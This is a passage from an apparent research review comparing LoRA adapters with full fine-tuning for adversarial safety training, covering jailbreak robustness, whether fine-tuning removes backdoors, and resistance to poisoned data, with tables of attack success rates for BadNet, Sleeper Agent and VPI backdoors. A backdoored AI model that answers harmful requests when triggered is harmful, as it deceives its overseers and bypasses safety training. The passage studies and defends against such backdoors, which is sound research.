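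Madry and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, whereas safety training starts from a model that already refuses many harmful requests. A model trained with an adapter still uses the full capacity of its frozen weights. Even a rank-8 adapter on every matrix in Llama-3-8B has about 21 million parameters, or about 4,200 for each of the 5,000 harmful requests in ReFAT's training set.

Dataset size affects how well LoRA works. In ordinary fine-tuning, Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but learned less efficiently when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. According to Liang and colleagues' summary, Jang and colleagues (2024) showed theoretically that with N training examples, a rank above √N is enough to remove spurious local minima, which are poor solutions where training can get stuck.

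For ReFAT's 10,150 examples, √N is about 101, so rank 128 meets the condition and rank 64 doesn't. This fits the continued improvement at high ranks, but may be a coincidence. RR training uses up to 2,400 texts, for which √N is 49, yet rank 16 works well. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The proof also assumes that the weights change so little that the model's output is almost linear in them, and it's unclear what should count as one example when every reply contains many tokens.

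Adversarial training may require more capacity than one would estimate from the number of requests, because the attack changes as the model learns. ReFAT re-estimates the refusal direction about 79 times in one pass through the data, and targeted LAT searches for a separate perturbation for each request. If so, a higher rank should help most when training includes many different attacks, even if the number of requests stays the same.

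### Does LoRA leave backdoors in place?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger, such as an unusual word. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) studied whether fine-tuning on clean data removes backdoors. They used BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA models, two triggers and three text-classification datasets: SST-2 and CR for sentiment, and CoLA for grammar. The next table averages their published results over the six combinations of model and trigger. Here the ASR is the share of triggered texts to which the model gives the attacker's chosen label.

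| Dataset | ASR after full fine-tuning | ASR after LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 36.1% | 97.8% |
| CR | 54.5% | 95.9% |
| CoLA | 99.6% | 100.0% |

All three rows support the claim that LoRA leaves backdoors in place, but the claim that full fine-tuning removes them holds only partly on the sentiment datasets and not at all on CoLA. Luong and Chen took both sets of results from an earlier paper instead of running the comparison themselves.

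They argue that the main cause is the size and direction of the update, not its rank. For a single linear classifier, they prove that an adapter overrides the backdoor once its scaling factor s exceeds

$$s^{\star}=\frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\Delta}}$$

σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the original weights and of the adapter's product BA. ρ_bd measures how strongly the original weights favour the attacker's label, ρ_cl how strongly the adapter favours the correct one, and ρ_tr how much the trigger can disturb the adapter's contribution. The result requires ρ_cl to exceed ρ_tr. If σ_pre is 20, σ_Δ is 0.5, and ρ_bd, ρ_cl and ρ_tr are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the threshold is 40, whereas an adapter with rank 8 and α = 16 has a scaling factor of only 2. The rank enters the formula only through its effect on the other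 quantities.

An experiment on LLaMA suggests that the size of the update matters. When Luong and Chen scaled up a trained LoRA update, the backdoor's success rate dropped sharply only once the scaling factor was large. At a factor of 128, accuracy on clean text fell too. Their method, RoRA, also steers the update away from the original weights' directions during training, then rescales it in the top three layers. With ranks of only 8 and 16, RoRA's average ASR was 9.3% on SST-2 and 5.1% on CR, well below that of full fine-tuning.

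Low rank therefore didn't prevent the model from forgetting these backdoors. Luong and Chen varied the rank only for RoRA, so a higher rank might still help ordinary LoRA. Their explanation, that LoRA makes only small adjustments to models that can already do the task, fits some cases less well than others. For example, the backdoored LLaMA model started at 51% accuracy on SST-2, close to guessing. LoRA raised this to about 96%, yet the trigger still worked every time.

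The loss in clean fine-tuning never penalises the backdoor, so any forgetting is a side effect. Adversarial safety training directly penalises harmful replies to the attacks it includes, so the backdoor is most comparable to a jailbreak absent from that training. If adapters disturb less of the original behaviour, they may also leave more of the weaknesses that training doesn't target.

### Resistance to poisoned data

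Liang and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which a clean model trains on data that an attacker has altered. Their theory uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly two examples change a network's output during training. They predicted that LoRA's smaller range of possible updates would make hidden triggers harder to learn but leave the model more sensitive to random label errors.

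They tested this on BERT-large with rank-8 adapters and five random seeds. Flipped labels reduced accuracy more for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, especially on some datasets. With a backdoor in the data, LoRA did better than full fine-tuning by up to 30% on some datasets and about equally well on one. When they varied the rank from 4 to 512, LoRA was more robust to flipped labels and less robust to backdoors at higher ranks.

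Different learning rates weaken the rank comparison. Full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA used a learning rate of 0.000003, a tenth of the rate for low-rank LoRA. The lower rate could itself protect a model from flipped labels, because the model would memorise fewer of them. It is less likely to explain why high-rank adapters were more vulnerable to backdoors, since slower training should make a trigger harder to learn.

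In a smaller test that involved jailbreaks more directly, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on instruction data in which 2% of the examples taught the model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present.

| Type of backdoor | ASR after full fine-tuning | ASR after LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 90.9% | 84.8% |
| Sleeper Agent | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| VPI | 86.9% | 84.8% |

All six results correspond to whole numbers out of 99, which suggests that the test used 99 requests. The largest gap, 6.1 points, would then have a standard error of about 4.6 points. LoRA did better in every comparison, but no single difference is large enough to rule out chance. Both kinds of update left the backdoor working on most requests.

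LoRA resists new backdoors better than full-parameter updates do, but it also fails to remove old ones. Both results fit the idea that LoRA changes a model's existing behaviour less. The greater damage from flipped labels doesn't fit it so well, so the idea is too simple an account of LoRA, even before we apply it to jailbreaks.

### Predictions for jailbreaks

Most of these arguments lead to testable predictions about adversarial safety training. Liang and colleagues' results apply only if the training data contains errors or deliberate poisoning, such as harmful requests paired with helpful answers. They don't show whether low-rank or full-parameter training on clean data would make a model more resistant to jailbreaks.

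| Prediction | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Refusal needs few directions, so robustness stops improving at a low rank | At equal utility and with separate tuning, the ASR keeps falling well above that rank |
| Varied attacks need more capacity | Training on more kinds of attack doesn't widen the gap between low and high ranks |
| A low-rank update fails mainly because it is too small | A low-rank adapter remains easier to jailbreak at equal utility after tuning its learning rate and scale |
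| Adapters leave more untrained weaknesses in place | A full-parameter update has no greater advantage against new attacks than against those in training |
| Low ranks suffer more from mislabelled examples | Flipping the same share of labels weakens low-rank and full-parameter models equally |

The ReFAT rank sweep counts against the first prediction, at least for ranks below 128, but it did not tune each rank separately, so the third remains a possible explanation. A first test that needs little compute would be to scale up the trained rank-8 update as far as possible while its utility still matches the rank-128 adapter's. If this closed the gap in ASR, the rank-8 adapter would already have had enough directions.
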